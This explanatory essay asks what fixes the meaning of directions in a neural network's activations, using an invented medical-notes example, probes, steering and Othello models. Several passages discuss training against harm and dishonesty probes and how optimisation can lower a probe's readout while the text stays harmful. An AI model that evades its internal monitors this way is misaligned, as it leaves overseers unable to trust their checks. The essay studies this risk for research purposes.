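# What fixes the meaning of a neural network's internal representations, and whether a new training loss changes it

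## What it means for a hidden direction to stand for something

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through many steps of arithmetic. Researchers who study those steps often say that a pattern in the intermediate numbers represents, for example, that a sentence is true, that a request is harmful, or that a piece occupies a certain square of a game board. Developers already rely on such claims when they monitor models for deception, and some have begun to use them in training. Philosophers of mind have long asked what would make this kind of claim true, and they have proposed more than one answer.

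### Activations, directions and readouts

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them using its own stored numbers (the weights), and passes on a new list. An activation, written h, is the list that one layer computes for one input. In a large language model, h has thousands of entries. Training sets the weights. An algorithm measures how bad the model's outputs are as a number called the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. In ordinary training, nobody specifies what any entry of h should stand for.

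One can picture h as a point in a space with as many dimensions as h has entries. A direction in that space is a fixed list of numbers w, as long as h, and the following sum measures how far the activation lies along it:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

In an example with only three entries, h = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) give w·h = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. A different input produces a different h, but w stays the same, so w·h varies with the input. If it is higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, a researcher will be tempted to call w the harm direction.

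The usual way to find such a w is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations and predicts a labelled property. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where b is a constant, and a score above zero means the probe predicts that the property is present. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses scores of this form. It also uses a simpler method in which w is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. The score for a particular activation is called the readout. A property is decodable if some probe can recover it from the activations.

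A researcher fits the probe from outside the network, which would run the same without it. So a good probe shows that the information can be extracted from the network, but not whether the network uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that even a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a model that does not use the property at all.

To find out what the network does with a state, researchers intervene by changing the activation directly and observing what changes downstream. Ablation removes a component. If w has length 1 (as in the example above), replacing h with h − (w·h)w makes the readout along w exactly zero. Steering adds a component. Replacing h with h + αw raises w·h by α and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. When such changes systematically alter the model's behaviour, they strengthen the evidence from a successful probe. Prasad,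 Watts and colleagues (2026) observe in *Features as Rewards* that there is then evidence that the model uses an internal variable tied to the concept, not just that its activations correlate with the concept.

Neither operation is as precise as the algebra suggests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that the same activations can carry information about several properties at once, so an edit aimed at one property may disturb another.

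### Vehicle and content

The word "representation" has a loose sense and a strict one, and switching between them causes much confusion. In machine learning, any intermediate activation counts as a representation. This usage is harmless, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend it as useful for engineering. Philosophers use the strict sense, in which a representation is a state that stands for something and can therefore be wrong.

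Philosophers call the physical or numerical state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In a fuel gauge, the vehicle is the needle's position and the content is the amount of fuel in the tank. The needle's position can be mistaken only because it indicates how much fuel there is. Misrepresentation occurs when the vehicle represents something that is not so, as when the needle points to "half full" and the tank is empty.

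Explanations of network behaviour often need the strict sense of representation. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifying the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. Real explanations will be messier, and this one may be false, but it can be true or false only if some state inside BERT can represent a word's part of speech and can represent it incorrectly. Saying only that BERT computed an activation would not explain the mistake.

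For a direction, the vehicle is the numerical fact that an activation lies far enough along w. The content, if there is any, is what the direction stands for, such as harm, truth or a noun. The field's favourite word, "feature", blurs the two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers apply it both to things inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and to things in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Which contents a model represents is a separate question from which of its parts carry them.

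The second of these questions became disputed in late 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the right units are single neurons, and estimated that in one open language model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most current tools still work with directions or learned features. The question of what fixes content arises on either view, because a single neuron is a direction whose w has only one nonzero entry.

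### The medical notes

In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 medical notes, one per patient, and predicts the next line of each file. The next line is "discharged" exactly when the patient has recovered, and 500 of the patients have. One direction in the middle of the network has a readout that is either clearly high ("on") or clearly low ("off"). It is on for 450 of the recovered patients and 50 of the others. Those 50 are the only unrecovered patients whose notes are cheerfully worded.

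| Patients | Direction on | Direction off |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered (500) | 450 | 50 |
| Not recovered, cheerful note (50) | 50 | 0 |
| Not recovered, any other note (450) | 0 | 450 |

If a researcher intervenes to turn the direction on, the model gives "discharged" a probability of 0.9, and if the researcher turns it off, 0.1. These probabilities match the share of patients who have recovered, which is 90% (450 of 500) when the direction is on and 10% (50 of 500) when it is off. A model with only this on-or-off state to go by could not do better under the usual loss for this kind of prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Its average loss would be about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that always answered 0.5.

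For every unrecovered patient, the direction follows the wording of the note (second row of the table). So although it seems natural to call this the recovery direction and to count the 50 cheerful notes as its errors, it may never have stood for recovery, and those 50 cases may not be errors.

### Putting a readout into the loss

So far the direction has only been an object of study. Suppose that a developer now takes its readout, adds it to the loss, and trains the model further. The new loss has the form

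L_new = L_task + λC

where L_task is the original loss, C is a cost that the developer computes from the concept's readout, and λ sets how much that cost matters. C is a concept loss. Fel and colleagues state their general framework in just this form, with C measuring how far the model violates a rule about a concept.

A concept loss can also replace the original one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the only signal for better behaviour. With a single probe, the penalty on each piece of text the model writes is max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's readout, so the penalty shrinks as z falls and reaches zero at z = −1. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

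One reason to want this is to save money. Prasad and colleagues wanted to stop a language model from making things up, but checking a long answer for false claims is expensive because a strong outside model has to pick out the claims and search the web for each. They had such a grader label a set of examples, trained probes on the activations of the model they wanted to improve, and then used the probes instead of the grader to assign rewards. The probes were about 90 times cheaper to run per attempted retraction or correction. The method assumes that a model trained on enough text already has internal states that track whether a claim is well supported, even when its answers don't reflect them.

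Another reason is that we can't tell from a model's outputs why it produced them. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the model's score depends on it. Ordinary training doesn't favor one internal feature over another if both lower the loss equally well. Libon and colleagues similarly worry that capable models may learn only to produce responses that look right during training.

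Training against a harm score could make the score unreliable. A low score is meant to indicate harmless text, but once the loss rewards low scores, the training algorithm may lower them in any way that works, including ways that leave the text just as harmful. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, treat this evasion of probes as a central concern for the approach. Fel and colleagues call it "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, whereas the algorithm is only reducing the loss.

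Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has grown less confident in how much a model's outputs and written reasoning reveal, because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. That makes internal readings more valuable, and it becomes more important to keep them out of training so that they remain a fair test. Neel Nanda, who runs interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes this objection to training on internal states seriously in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but does not think it settles the matter. All training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour people want, and Nanda thinks experiments should determine whether training on internal states does more damage than training on outputs.

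Experiments can show whether a probe still separates harmful text from harmless text after training, but they don't settle how to describe a failure. Suppose the harm readout is low on a plainly harmful text. The direction may still stand for harm and misrepresent this text, or it may no longer stand for harm, in which case the low score is not a false report about harm. The activation is the same under both descriptions, so choosing between them requires an account of what gives the direction its content.

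### What an account of content has to deliver

There are three competing accounts of what gives an internal state its content. On the correlational account, a state's content is what the state carries information about. On the role account, content depends on the state's causal role, above all its effects on later computation and on the model's predictions. On the history account, called teleosemantics in philosophy, content depends on what selection or training shaped the state to do. A concept loss is awkward for anyone who has been using all three accounts at once, because it adds to a direction's history but may or may not change its correlations and its role.

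Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding thinks rival theories can share these criteria, but does not claim that together they define representation. Landau and Keren propose much the same criteria and add a fourth requirement, that one must first identify the states that bear the content.

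An account of what a direction stands for should distinguish content from mere correlation. In the medical notes, the direction correlates with recovery, but it will also correlate with other things that accompany recovery, perhaps shorter notes or fewer prescriptions, and we wouldn't say it stands for all of these. The problem is worse in larger models. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a given property grows with the size of the model.

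An account should also allow for error. If a direction stood for whatever turned it on, it could never be on by mistake, and the 50 cheerful notes would count as correct detections of "recovered or cheerfully described". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. An account that is too quick to call activations mistakes is no better, since it could defend any label by dismissing the cases that don't fit.

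The vehicle, meaning whatever carries the content, is harder to identify than the formula w·h makes it look. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a language model has several kinds of vehicle, among them directions and distances between activations, and distinguishes the content stored in the weights from the content of the activations. Further training makes the vehicle harder to identify because w stays fixed as the researcher recorded it, while the layers that produce and use h change. If a new probe finds the concept along a different direction w′ after training, the old vehicle may have lost its content, or the vehicle may have moved. We can't clearly answer whether the direction still means harm until we define what counts as the same vehicle.

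Finally, an account should help predict what interventions do. If we say that the direction stands for recovery, people will expect turning it on to make "discharged" more likely, and it does, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. This supports the label, but less strongly than it first appears. Philosophers call the part of a system that uses a state the state's consumer, and here the consumer is the later layers. If the direction stood for cheerful wording, and the later layers treated cheerful wording as good evidence of recovery, the same intervention would produce the same two probabilities.

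## Content as correlation with the world

On the correlational account, which philosophers also call informational semantics, an internal state represents something if it correlates with it, as a fuel gauge's needle does with the level in the tank. The account fits current practice closely, because most of the evidence researchers offer for calling something a truth direction or a harm direction is correlational. The medical notes are simple enough that we can apply the account to them with exact numbers.

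### Information in a signal

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the account in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Communication engineers measure how much information a channel transmits on average, but Dretske wanted to say which information one particular signal carries. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition: a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability of its being so is 1 given the signal, and less than 1 without it. (Both probabilities take for granted whatever the receiver already knows.)

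Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal that made it 0.91 probable that a patient has recovered, and 0.91 probable that the patient is under 40, would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the patient is both, because the joint probability could be below 0.9. Information could also be lost as it passed from one signal to the next. If a note is 91% reliable about the patient, and a summary is 91% reliable about the note, the summary may be less than 90% reliable about the patient, even though each step meets the threshold.

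Dretske also required the dependence to be lawful. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at 72°F, because its reading wouldn't change if the other room cooled.

By this standard, the direction in the medical notes never carries the information that a patient has recovered, even in the 450 cases where the patient has, because the probability of recovery when the direction is "on" is only 0.9. Few states in a trained network are likely to reach 1. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes calls the demand for probability 1 a mistake, but one that doesn't undermine the general plan.

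Brian Skyrms, who studies how signalling evolves, made information a matter of degree in a 2010 book. Skyrms measures how far a signal shifts the probability of a state of the world:

information about the state = log₂ [P(state given signal) / P(state)]

Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, illustrate this with the lanterns that told Paul Revere how the British army was coming. If a land attack has probability 0.5 beforehand and 1 once a single lantern appears, the lantern carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information about a land attack. In the medical notes, "on" raises the probability of recovery from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. It also lowers the probability of non-recovery from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. For Skyrms, the content of a signal is the full list of these values, one for each state.

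We get a single figure for "on" by weighting each shift by the probability of that state given the signal: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−2.32) = 0.53 bits. "Off" gives the same figure with the states swapped, so the average over both readings is also 0.53 bits. This average is the mutual information between the direction and recovery. It would be 0 if the direction and recovery were independent, and 1 bit if they matched in every case.

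### What a probe measures

Researchers who define a feature as a direction often define it by correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a feature as a direction along which activations vary systematically with some property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the success of linear probes among the evidence that networks represent concepts as directions.

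Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between activations and a property. When used as a probe for recovery in the medical notes example, the direction correctly classifies 450 recovered and 450 unrecovered patients, an accuracy of 90%. For a property that half the cases have, 90% accuracy guarantees at least 0.53 bits of mutual information, and the activations may contain more information that this probe misses.

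A probe's accuracy is evidence only that a network's activations correlate with a property. Belinkov stresses that this accuracy depends on the type of probe and the labelled examples, and that probes can extract a good deal even from a network with random weights. In one experiment Belinkov describes, researchers built training data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was not useful for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations.

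Calcott and colleagues give a cleaner example, in which an organism senses a cue and its sensor sends the same on-or-off signal down two channels. One channel leads to the part that acts, and the other leads nowhere. Both carry exactly 1 bit about what the organism will do, so an observer could predict its behaviour equally well from either, and mutual information can't show which one causes the behaviour.

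A defender of the correlational account can accept this by granting that the signal in the dead end has the same content as the other, but will find error harder to explain.

### The disjunction problem

The content "recovered, or unrecovered with a cheerful note" is true of 550 patients, and the direction is on for 500 of them and for nobody else. Given "on", its probability is 1, so the direction carries this information by Dretske's strict definition. The mutual information is 0.76 bits, against 0.53 for recovery. Used as a probe, the direction would score 95% on labels for this property. Nobody would think to label the notes that way, but anyone who judged by fit alone would have to prefer this content to "recovered", and would then count none of the 50 cheerful notes as a false alarm.

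The same construction works for any state. Suppose a state usually occurs when A is true, but B sometimes triggers it too. The state correlates at least as well with "A, or B of the kind that triggers it" as with A alone. If that is its content, every B case is correct, although we would like to say that the state represents A and that the B cases are errors. Misses can be removed in the same way, by excluding from the content the recovered patients for whom the direction stays off. After both changes, the content is "whatever turns the direction on", which fits perfectly, at 1 bit.

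In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen bring the problem to interpretability with a well-known example, in which someone looks out of the window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. They imagine a model with an activation vector for horses that is also active for a picture of a cow at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active exactly when horses are involved would pass this one over, or would find it and conclude that it was polysemantic, meaning that it mixes several concepts, when the model had mistaken a cow for a horse.

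Real features raise the same question. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) is named after a feature labeled "coffee" that also responds to coffins. One could call the coffins errors, relabel the feature "coffee or coffins", or suspect that it responds to the letters "coff", which both words share. More examples would help rule out the spelling explanation, but they wouldn't help to choose between "coffee, with errors" and "coffee or coffins", because those two descriptions predict the same activations.

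A more sophisticated statistic doesn't obviously help either. Skyrms's measure for single states makes the problem worse, since "on" doubles the probability of "unrecovered with a cheerful note" from 0.05 to 0.1. By this measure, "on" carries one bit of information about the cases we wanted to call errors, which is more than the 0.85 bits it carries about recovery.

Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) has a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Rupert holds that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members trigger it most reliably. Recovered patients trigger the direction 90% of the time, and unrecovered patients with cheerful notes trigger it every time. Rupert can exclude the second group because it is not a natural kind, unlike dogs or gold. But recovery, harm and truth are probably not natural kinds either.

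In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) tested 8 basic theories that rely only on probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids of them, against the disjunction problem and the distality problem. To handle the distality problem, a theory has to explain why a state stands for a distant object and not for something nearer in the causal chain, such as the light that the object reflects. Some theories could handle the first problem and some could handle the second, but none could handle both.

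### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave the disjunction problem its name in 1984, tried to solve it without bringing in anything but causes and the laws that connect them. Fodor's idea was that errors depend on correct uses, and not the reverse. A cow at night turns on the horse state only because horses turn it on and the cow looks like one. If cows stopped turning it on, horses still would. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state means *horse* if it meets three conditions:

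1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, while horses would cause it regardless.
3. This dependence holds at a single moment, so that breaking the link from horses would break the other links at once. It is not a matter of which link came first.

The theory also covers triggers that are not errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of dogs when no dog is present. That person has no false belief, yet we don't want the state to mean "dog, or question about Fido". Fodor can say that the question causes the thought only because dogs cause it. Such triggers are normal in language models, because text about horses activates a horse direction whether or not there is a horse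 anywhere.

Researchers could test for asymmetric dependence in a network by ablating components. Suppose an image model's horse direction takes its input from three earlier components, which respond to a mane, a long head and a large four-legged outline, and that a cow at night activates the direction only through the outline component. Ablating that component would stop the cow from activating the direction, but most horses would still activate it. Stopping all horses would require ablating all three components, which would also stop the cow. This is the asymmetry Fodor wanted, and the test satisfies the third condition as long as the researcher doesn't retrain the model between steps.

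The medical notes might give a different result. If the direction responds only to cheerful wording, then recovered patients and unrecovered patients described cheerfully activate it through the same components, and no ablation would stop one group from activating it without also stopping the other. The encyclopedia describes this difficulty for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. Each mineral triggers the state only if the other does, so the dependence runs both ways and, under the theory, the state can't mean either mineral.

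Another objection applies even when the test succeeds. Horses affect the model only through how they look. If horses looked different, they would no longer turn the direction on, but pictures with the old appearance still would. So the link from horses depends on the link from the appearance, and the direction seems to mean "horse-like appearance". If many different appearances turn the direction on, there may be no single link that all the others depend on, and then the theory assigns the direction no meaning.

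The objection most relevant to interpretability is that an electrode in the brain could trigger a neural state whether or not horses trigger it, which violates the second condition. Steering does the same to a network. A researcher who adds αw to an activation turns the direction on, and this would work just as well if no horse had ever turned it on. Unless Fodor can exclude such causes, a direction would fail the test as soon as somebody steered with it.

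Finally, the account has to explain why the state's response to cows depends in this way on its response to horses. Saying that the state means *horse* and the cow resembles one would assume the meaning that the account is supposed to explain. The network's training, or the function that training gave the state, might provide a better explanation, but using either would mean turning to the history account.

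### Which data

Correlation is always measured over a population. Two hospitals might use the same medical model and differ only in how many of their 500 unrecovered patients have cheerful notes.

| Unrecovered patients with cheerful notes | P(recovered given on) | Information in "on" about recovery | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.85 bits | 0.53 bits |
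| 250 | 0.64 | 0.36 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 500 | 0.47 | −0.08 bits | 0.05 bits |

At the first hospital, the direction meets even Dretske's standard for carrying the information that a patient has recovered. At the last, a patient is slightly less likely than average to have recovered when the direction is on. The network's weights are the same at both hospitals, and the direction responds to any given note in the same way. If correlation fixes content, either the direction means different things at different hospitals or one hospital has to be the reference for what it means.

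Dretske recognised that information requires a fixed background. The pointer on a voltmeter carries information about the voltage only if we ignore the possibility that its spring has weakened. Dretske calls the things we hold fixed "channel conditions" and admits that choosing them is partly pragmatic. The choice is easy for a voltmeter because everyone agrees on what a working spring is. But a language model is trained on one mixture of text, trained further on another and used on a third, and there is no comparable agreement about which mixture to hold fixed.

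Fodor had two objections to settling the matter by counting only normal conditions, such as good light or competently written notes. First, if the state correlates with horses only in good light, the correlation gives us no reason to think it means *horse* rather than *horse in good light*. Second, even if in good light it means *horse*, we still need a reason to think it keeps that meaning after dark, when it correlates with "horse or cow".

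### Words and things

A language model trained only on text computes its activations from words. The words determine whether the direction is on, and a patient's recovery affects it only through what somebody wrote. So the direction carries 1 bit of information about the wording, the most an on-or-off state can carry, and 0.53 bits about recovery. The same limit applies to every direction in such a model: since text is its only input, no activation can carry more information about the world than about the text. This is the distality problem, with words in place of reflected light. Williams and colleagues leave open whether language models represent real things or only the distribution of words, but if the strongest correlation fixes content, it will never favor real things over words.

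In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) accept a result of this kind. They discuss a network that estimates age from photographs and calls a young face with painted wrinkles "old". They hold that the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles it responds to are there. On their view, the network indicates wrinkles and doesn't represent age at all.

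Emily Bender and Alexander Koller go further and use a thought experiment to cast doubt on any connection between a text-only model and the world. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages and begins to answer in their place. It has never come across a coconut or a tree, so it seems that its messages cannot be about these things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that people who deal with the world wrote the text, and that the world shaped what they wrote. For instance, stories tend to report events in the order they happened, and words that occur together often name things that occur together. This connects the model to the world indirectly, but many human connections to the world are indirect too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because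 others have passed the information on. On this view, a language model likewise gets information about the world from others and passes it on.

The reply counters the claim that a text-only model has no informational connection to the world. In the medical notes, that connection is 0.53 bits. This doesn't show that the direction stands for recovery rather than for the wording that reports it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't say that it does. They consider such connections the easiest part of the problem, because every effect carries information about its cause. They add that the system must also use the information and have the function of carrying it.

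### Correlation after a concept loss

Suppose a developer trains a model to lower its harm readout, a score computed from a direction in the model's activations. On the correlational account, the direction represents harm as long as it correlates with harm, regardless of what the new loss rewards or how later layers use the direction. If training has lowered the readout on harmful and harmless text alike, so that the correlation is gone, the direction no longer represents harm. If the readout has fallen only on harmful text written as fiction, the direction still correlates with harm, but it correlates more closely with "harmful and not fiction". If that is what the direction represents, the low scores on harmful stories are correct.

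Successful training also changes the data. Suppose the direction is on for 90% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones, and half of what the model writes in tests is harmful. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, as in the medical notes. After training, only 2% of the model's texts are harmful, and the direction still responds to each kind of text at the same rates. The mutual information falls to about 0.05 bits because harmful texts are now rare, while the information that a single "on" carries about harm rises from 0.85 bits to 2.96. The direction's connection with harm therefore appears mostly lost by one measure and stronger by the other, although only the frequency of harmful texts has changed.

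A developer can avoid this by measuring before and after training on the same set of texts, but the result depends on which texts they choose. If the set consists of text that the model wrote before the training, it may contain hardly any of the harmful fiction that now gets a low score, and the content will seem intact, whereas with a set made up largely of such fiction, the content will seem to have gone. Both measurements can be accurate, and the correlational account gives no reason to treat either set as the right one.

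## Content as the role a state plays in producing predictions

According to the role account, a state's causes and effects determine its meaning. Philosophers call this view conceptual-role semantics, and it extends the older idea that the meaning of a word is its use. The view suits neural networks in one respect, because researchers can change any activation and observe exactly what follows. But it doesn't easily explain why some of a state's causes count as errors, or how a state in a model trained only on text could be about anything outside the text.

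### What counts as a role

The philosopher Gilbert Harman did much to revive the view, and Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, developed a version for cognitive science. Block's example is the arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal", a sentence in a system's internal code. The arrow means "if … then" because of how the sentence interacts with others, and any other mark with the same effects would mean the same thing. When the system also contains "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal", and when it contains "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat". When it has to find out whether Felix is an animal, it starts looking for "Felix is a cat".

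Some of a state's causes and effects have nothing to do with its meaning, so its conceptual role includes only those that matter to inference, decisions and the like. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which leaves out their effects on what they eat and what eats them. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that a conceptual role covers possible effects as well as actual ones, such as what a thought would have led to if the thinker's other states had been different. Intervening on a network measures effects of this kind.

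Harman and Block disagree about where a role ends. Block's roles are "short-armed" and stop at the skin, with signals from the senses at one end and bodily movements at the other. Harman's are "long-armed" and extend into the world, so he thinks part of what makes something the concept of red is its involvement in seeing red objects.

For a language model, the boundary between the short-armed and long-armed roles is the text it reads and writes, rather than the skin. In the medical notes example, the direction's short-armed role is to respond to certain wordings by raising the probability of "discharged" from 0.1 to 0.9. Its long-armed role also includes the patient whose recovery led someone to write those words, and what the hospital does with the prediction.

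### Roles inside a language model

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used this view to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They deny that a word gets its meaning from the objects it refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning, although no such machine could exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Each of these would be a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A language model that has learned how stamps, letters, payment and delivery are related has therefore acquired part of the concept, even if it could not pick out a stamp on a table.

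If roles fix meaning, then nobody can infer what a model's internal states mean from its architecture, training data or objective, because those facts may leave open how the states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill make this point against sceptics who argue that a system trained only to predict words can't mean anything by them. It applies equally to a developer who adds a harm readout to the loss. The concept loss is not part of the network and does nothing when the network runs, so on this account the developer can't tell from its formula whether the direction still means harm. The developer has to look at what now activates the direction and what it now does.

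Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is weaker than their argument requires, because much of it concerns distances between a model's internal vectors. For instance, they cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, with similar colours close together. But the later layers may never use such a pattern, just as they may never use a property that a probe can decode. Finding a state's role therefore requires changing the state and seeing whether the predictions change.

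### Harding's tests

Harding proposes a test for each of the three criteria for representation: information, use and misrepresentation. Each test splits the network at one layer, with the earlier layers computing an activation h and the later layers turning h into an output. A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion.

To test for use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. It is hard to know what to remove, because the later layers may read the property off the activation differently from the probe that the researcher happened to train. Harding therefore considers every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. If those layers were linear, for example, only linear probes would qualify. What Harding calls an ablate intervention must meet two conditions:

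1. It makes every one of these probes less certain about the property.
2. It leaves the predictions of probes for all other properties almost unchanged.

If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. The second condition guards against false positives. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose we erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. BERT may have been using that information, or the edit may also have scrambled the sentence's grammatical structure and removed the information that "man" was the subject.

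Requiring that a system use the information a state carries rules out many of the accidental correlations that cause problems for the correlational account. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. People use the information about the streets to find their way, but they don't use the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

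Harding defines misrepresentation using a correct intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true label and again leaves other properties unchanged. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property. In the sentence about John dancing waltzes, the researcher would edit the activation until the probes labelled "waltzes" a noun. If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, its mistake would have come from representing "waltzes" as a verb.

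No experiment can meet these conditions exactly, since nobody can check every probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, and accepts that representation then becomes a matter of degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an easier test for misrepresentation. A researcher copies the relevant information from an input that has the property into the activation for one that lacks it, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property. This test shows that the state can be wrong after a researcher alters it, while Harding's can also show that it was wrong before any alteration.

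In the medical notes, recovery passes all three tests. The direction carries 0.53 bits of information about recovery. If setting the direction halfway between on and off makes the model predict 0.5 for every patient, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.69, so the model was using the direction. Turning the direction off for an unrecovered patient with a cheerful note lowers the probability of "discharged" from 0.9 to 0.1, which improves the prediction.

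But "recovered, or has a cheerful note" also passes the tests. The direction carries 0.76 bits of information about it, the same ablation does the same damage, and the 50 recovered patients for whom the direction is off still count as errors to correct. So the tests can show that a direction has a role and can be wrong without settling which of two overlapping contents it has.

### Swapping values between inputs

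A related method, causal abstraction, starts from a complete hypothesis about how the network works. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal diagram, such as "recovered → predict discharged", and checks whether some part of the network behaves like the variable in the diagram. Harding regards interventions on probed properties as a low-effort way to help find such matches.

The check consists of swapping values between inputs. The researcher runs the network on patient A and patient B, then gives A's activation the readout that B had. If w has length 1, the new activation is

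h_new = h_A + (w·h_B − w·h_A)w

With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and h_A = (2, −1, 3), A's readout is 3.6. If B's is 1.6, the formula subtracts 2w from h_A and gives (0.8, −1, 1.4), whose readout is 1.6. The part of h_A at right angles to w doesn't change. The researcher then works out what the diagram predicts for A when its variable is set to B's value. If the network's output matches the prediction for this pair and for other pairs of patients, the direction plays the role of that variable.

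This test of role is demanding because it specifies what the output should change to, not just that it should change. But it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. In the medical notes, the output after a swap depends only on whether the direction was on for B. The direction matches recovery for 90% of patients, so 90% of randomly chosen swaps come out as the recovery diagram predicts. If the variable is "recovered, or has a cheerful note", 95% do, and if it is "has wording of the kind that turns the direction on", all of them do. These percentages match the scores each description would get as a label for a probe. The test compares the network with a diagram of what it computes, and a network that responds to cheerful notes as if they reported recovery computes something closer to the disjunction.

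### The board-game models

The standard demonstration that an internal state plays the role of something in the world, or at least in a game, uses Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves such as "D3, E3" doesn't directly show who holds which square.

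In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network only on such lists, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes the network as having 8 layers and learning from 20 million games. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

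Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or blank. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on a network with random weights and 1.7% of the time on the trained one. This shows only that the board could be decoded from the activations. To test whether the network used the board to predict moves, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probes' output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the actual one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that some of the edited boards can't arise in ordinary play, so the network can't have been repeating what usually followed those positions in training.

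The same edits can show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues mapped this dependence for two networks, one trained on artificially generated games and the other on championship games, and the maps differed greatly. The state of a square can therefore play different roles in two networks that have learned the same game.

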